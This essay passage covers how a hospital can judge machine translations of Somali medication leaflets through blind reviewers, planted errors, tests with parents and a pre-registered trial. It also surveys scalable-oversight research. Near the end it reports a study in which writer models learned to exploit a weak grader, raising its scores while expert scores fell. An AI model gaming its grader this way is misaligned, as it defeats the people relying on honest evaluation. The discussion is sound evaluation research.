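A second expert can check the actual pages, but should have no stake in the result. Credence goods cause trouble partly because the expert who diagnoses the problem often sells the solution too, as when a mechanic finds a fault and then charges to repair it. A reviewer who works for the translation company has a reason to find few errors, while one who hopes to win the contract has a reason to find many. The hospital can pay reviewers a fixed fee, hide who made each translation, and bar the reviewers from the later work.

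If two reviewers work separately, a client can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first marks 12 serious errors, the second marks 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one marked, so probably found about half of all the errors. That half is 10 errors, so the total is about 20. Together they marked 16, so about four remain. The hospital can do this calculation without knowing Somali, as long as someone can match the marks. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers will then tend to miss the same ones.

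### Testing what readers do

The hospital can also test whether parents can follow the leaflet by giving it to Somali-speaking parents who haven't seen the English version. After reading it, the parents draw up the dose in a syringe and tell an interpreter when they would give it and what would make them come back. Staff compare the dose and the answers with the English version. Having parents show what they would do is better than asking whether they understood, since Mehandru and colleagues note that patients can overestimate how well they understand discharge instructions.

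Parents asked only for their opinion might call a leaflet clear even if it gives the wrong dose. In this test they would draw up that dose, and a nurse would see the mistake. However, the test covers only the facts that the staff ask about, and parents may answer some questions from experience. To allow for this, the hospital can ask the same questions of a few parents who have read a professional translation and a few who have read nothing.

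### Checking the reviewers

To catch careless raters and shared blind spots, a client can plant errors in the translation, such as a changed dose or a deleted warning. It can also pay another translator to plant subtler errors, such as a missing "not". If a rater finds 12 of 20 planted major errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69%.

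The client can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors there are. If the rater marks nine real major errors, the true number is probably nearer 15 (9 / 0.6), though anything from about 12 to 23 would fit the interval. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The client should also include some pages known to be good, because a rater who marks everything will find every planted error.

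Even professionals fail to mark some obvious errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators rate English–German translations, some of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with the words "squirrels are never". The translators marked the damaged words only 56% of the time, but they scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time. They had often noticed that something was wrong without marking it, so whether a rater passes such a test may depend on whether the client checks the marked errors or the scores.

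WMT stopped using planted errors to check raters in 2025 because of their cost and low reliability, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Instead, it had every rater complete a shared set of items, which shows who is harsh or erratic compared with the others, and collected two ratings of each segment. These methods suit a competition with many raters, but they can't reveal an error that every rater misses, so a hospital that has two reviewers and is worried about wrong doses still needs planted errors.

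A client can also check ratings against comparisons whose result they already know. Freitag (2022), in *A journey of MT research*, proposes two. Human translations should score at least as well as machine ones, and systems tuned to the subject should score at least as well as general-purpose ones. WMT's 2020 English–German ratings failed both checks, placing a human translation last and a general-purpose online system above three systems tuned for news. The professionals' error marks were consistent with both expectations.

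The first rule is less safe now that the best systems sometimes outscore professional translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, while machine translations that people had corrected averaged 1.3. The judge's developers could not tell from these ranks whether it was rewarding polish or penalising translators for departing from the original's sentence structure, so they left the question to WMT's human raters.

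A client can test raters with comparisons that have an obvious answer. Raters should prefer a careful human translation that a second translator has corrected to the output of a weak system, and any page to a damaged copy of itself. A rater who gets these wrong is not fit for the job, though getting them right doesn't prove that the rater can tell two good systems apart.

### AI help for the people who judge

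The hospital can at least hire someone who reads Somali. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has posed a puzzle in which no such person exists. A developer has plenty of text in English and in an unknown language, such as Klingon, but no translations between them and no one who speaks both. A model trained on this text becomes fluent in both languages and can probably translate. But nobody can tell which of two English translations of a Klingon sentence is more accurate, so human feedback can't train the model to translate well.

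One proposed remedy, *debate*, has two models argue before a human judge, but it does not easily work here. If one model argues that a word means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success", the evidence is faint hints in many passages, and the judge can't read the rest of those passages either. Christiano tentatively suggests training a helper model to explain Klingon so that a person can predict the next word of real Klingon text. Like the test with parents, this would judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Christiano calls the idea a vague hope and regards the problem as open. Hiring better raters can't solve it, because a model may learn things that no rater knows.

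Researchers can study a milder version of the problem while experts can still mark the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks that specialists can do but that neither ordinary people nor the model can do well alone. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions from many subjects and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had without it. The questions were multiple-choice, so participants could test the model's claims against a few given answers, which a hospital looking for an unknown error in a leaflet could not do.

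Zouhar and colleagues tested a way to help professional raters by having a program based on GPT-4 mark possible errors in each translation. The raters corrected these marks before scoring the translation.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored below the original | 86% | 76% |
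| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The researchers made sure the program left the planted errors unmarked, so the raters found the extra ones themselves. Reviewing the program's marks may have made them read more closely. But they were less likely to score the damaged version below the original, perhaps because the program's marks had already lowered the original's score. The higher agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both raters had seen the same suggestions. The assisted raters ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as the program did on its own. GPT-4 may have been the best system, but a client should not use an assistant built on the same model as one of the products being compared.

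AI can also reduce the amount of expert judgement needed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. A weaker model graded most of the output, and the researchers periodically improved this grader using an expert's detailed comments on a sample. Having the expert grade everything is the baseline in the table, which shows what share of the baseline's improvement each method achieved and how much less expert grading it needed.

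| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 8% | 39% |
| With instructions based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times less | Up to 35%, with 30 times less |
| Trained on the expert's comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

When the weaker model graded alone, the writers soon learned to exploit it, so its scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Training the grader on the expert's scores without the comments also made it easier to exploit. A client who pays for expert time should therefore ask the expert to explain the scores. In both experiments, though, the "expert" was a stronger language model, so the results do not show how well the method works with human experts.

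### The hospital's decision

The hospital should begin by writing down the decision it has to make. It can't replace its translators, because US rules require a qualified translator to review machine translations of important health documents. It can only decide whether to give them machine drafts to correct and, if so, which company's. Palmer notes that correcting a draft sometimes takes more effort than translating from scratch. The trial should therefore compare what families would receive: company A's corrected drafts, company B's corrected drafts, or translations from scratch.

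Before anyone sees a translation, the hospital's doctors list what each leaflet must tell parents. They define a serious error as one that could lead a parent to harm a child, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. The hospital decides to buy only if it can be confident that the share of leaflets with serious errors would be at most 5 percentage points higher than with translation from scratch. A smaller margin would be safer but require a larger trial.

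The hospital then draws 60 leaflets at random from those it has used in the past year, checking that neither company has seen them. Three translators produce three versions of each leaflet. Each translator does a third of every kind of version and never works on the same leaflet twice. Two other medical translators, independent of both companies, mark errors in all three versions without knowing which is which. They work separately, and a third translator settles disputes about serious errors. Each version also goes to a Somali-speaking parent for the practical test, and no parent sees two versions of the same leaflet.

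The hospital hides 20 planted serious errors among these pages, along with some pages known to be good and the raw output of a weak system. If a reviewer misses most of the planted errors or prefers the weak system to a careful human translation, the hospital replaces that reviewer before looking at the results. If it can't find reviewers who pass, it should buy nothing, because it has no way to tell whether the products are safe.

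Suppose that the reviewers pass and the trial produces these results.

| | Company A, corrected | Company B, corrected | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets with a serious error, out of 60 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Parents' answers that were right | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Translator's time per leaflet | 24 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

Company B looks better than company A and would save the translators more than a quarter of their time. But the hospital decided in advance that the rate of serious errors must not rise by 5 percentage points or more, and an equivalence test can check whether B meets that condition. Suppose the four leaflets with serious errors in B's version are different from the three with serious errors when translated from scratch. B's error rate is then 1.7 points higher, with a 90% interval from about 6 points lower to 9 points higher. Because the interval extends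 past 5 points, the hospital can't rule out an unacceptable increase. If B's corrected drafts were as safe as translation from scratch, the hospital would need about 290 leaflets for an 80% chance of showing that they meet the condition.

On this evidence the hospital should buy neither product, even though one of them beat the other. Because the leaflets that people translated from scratch had three serious errors, it should also pay a second translator to check each leaflet before a family takes it home.
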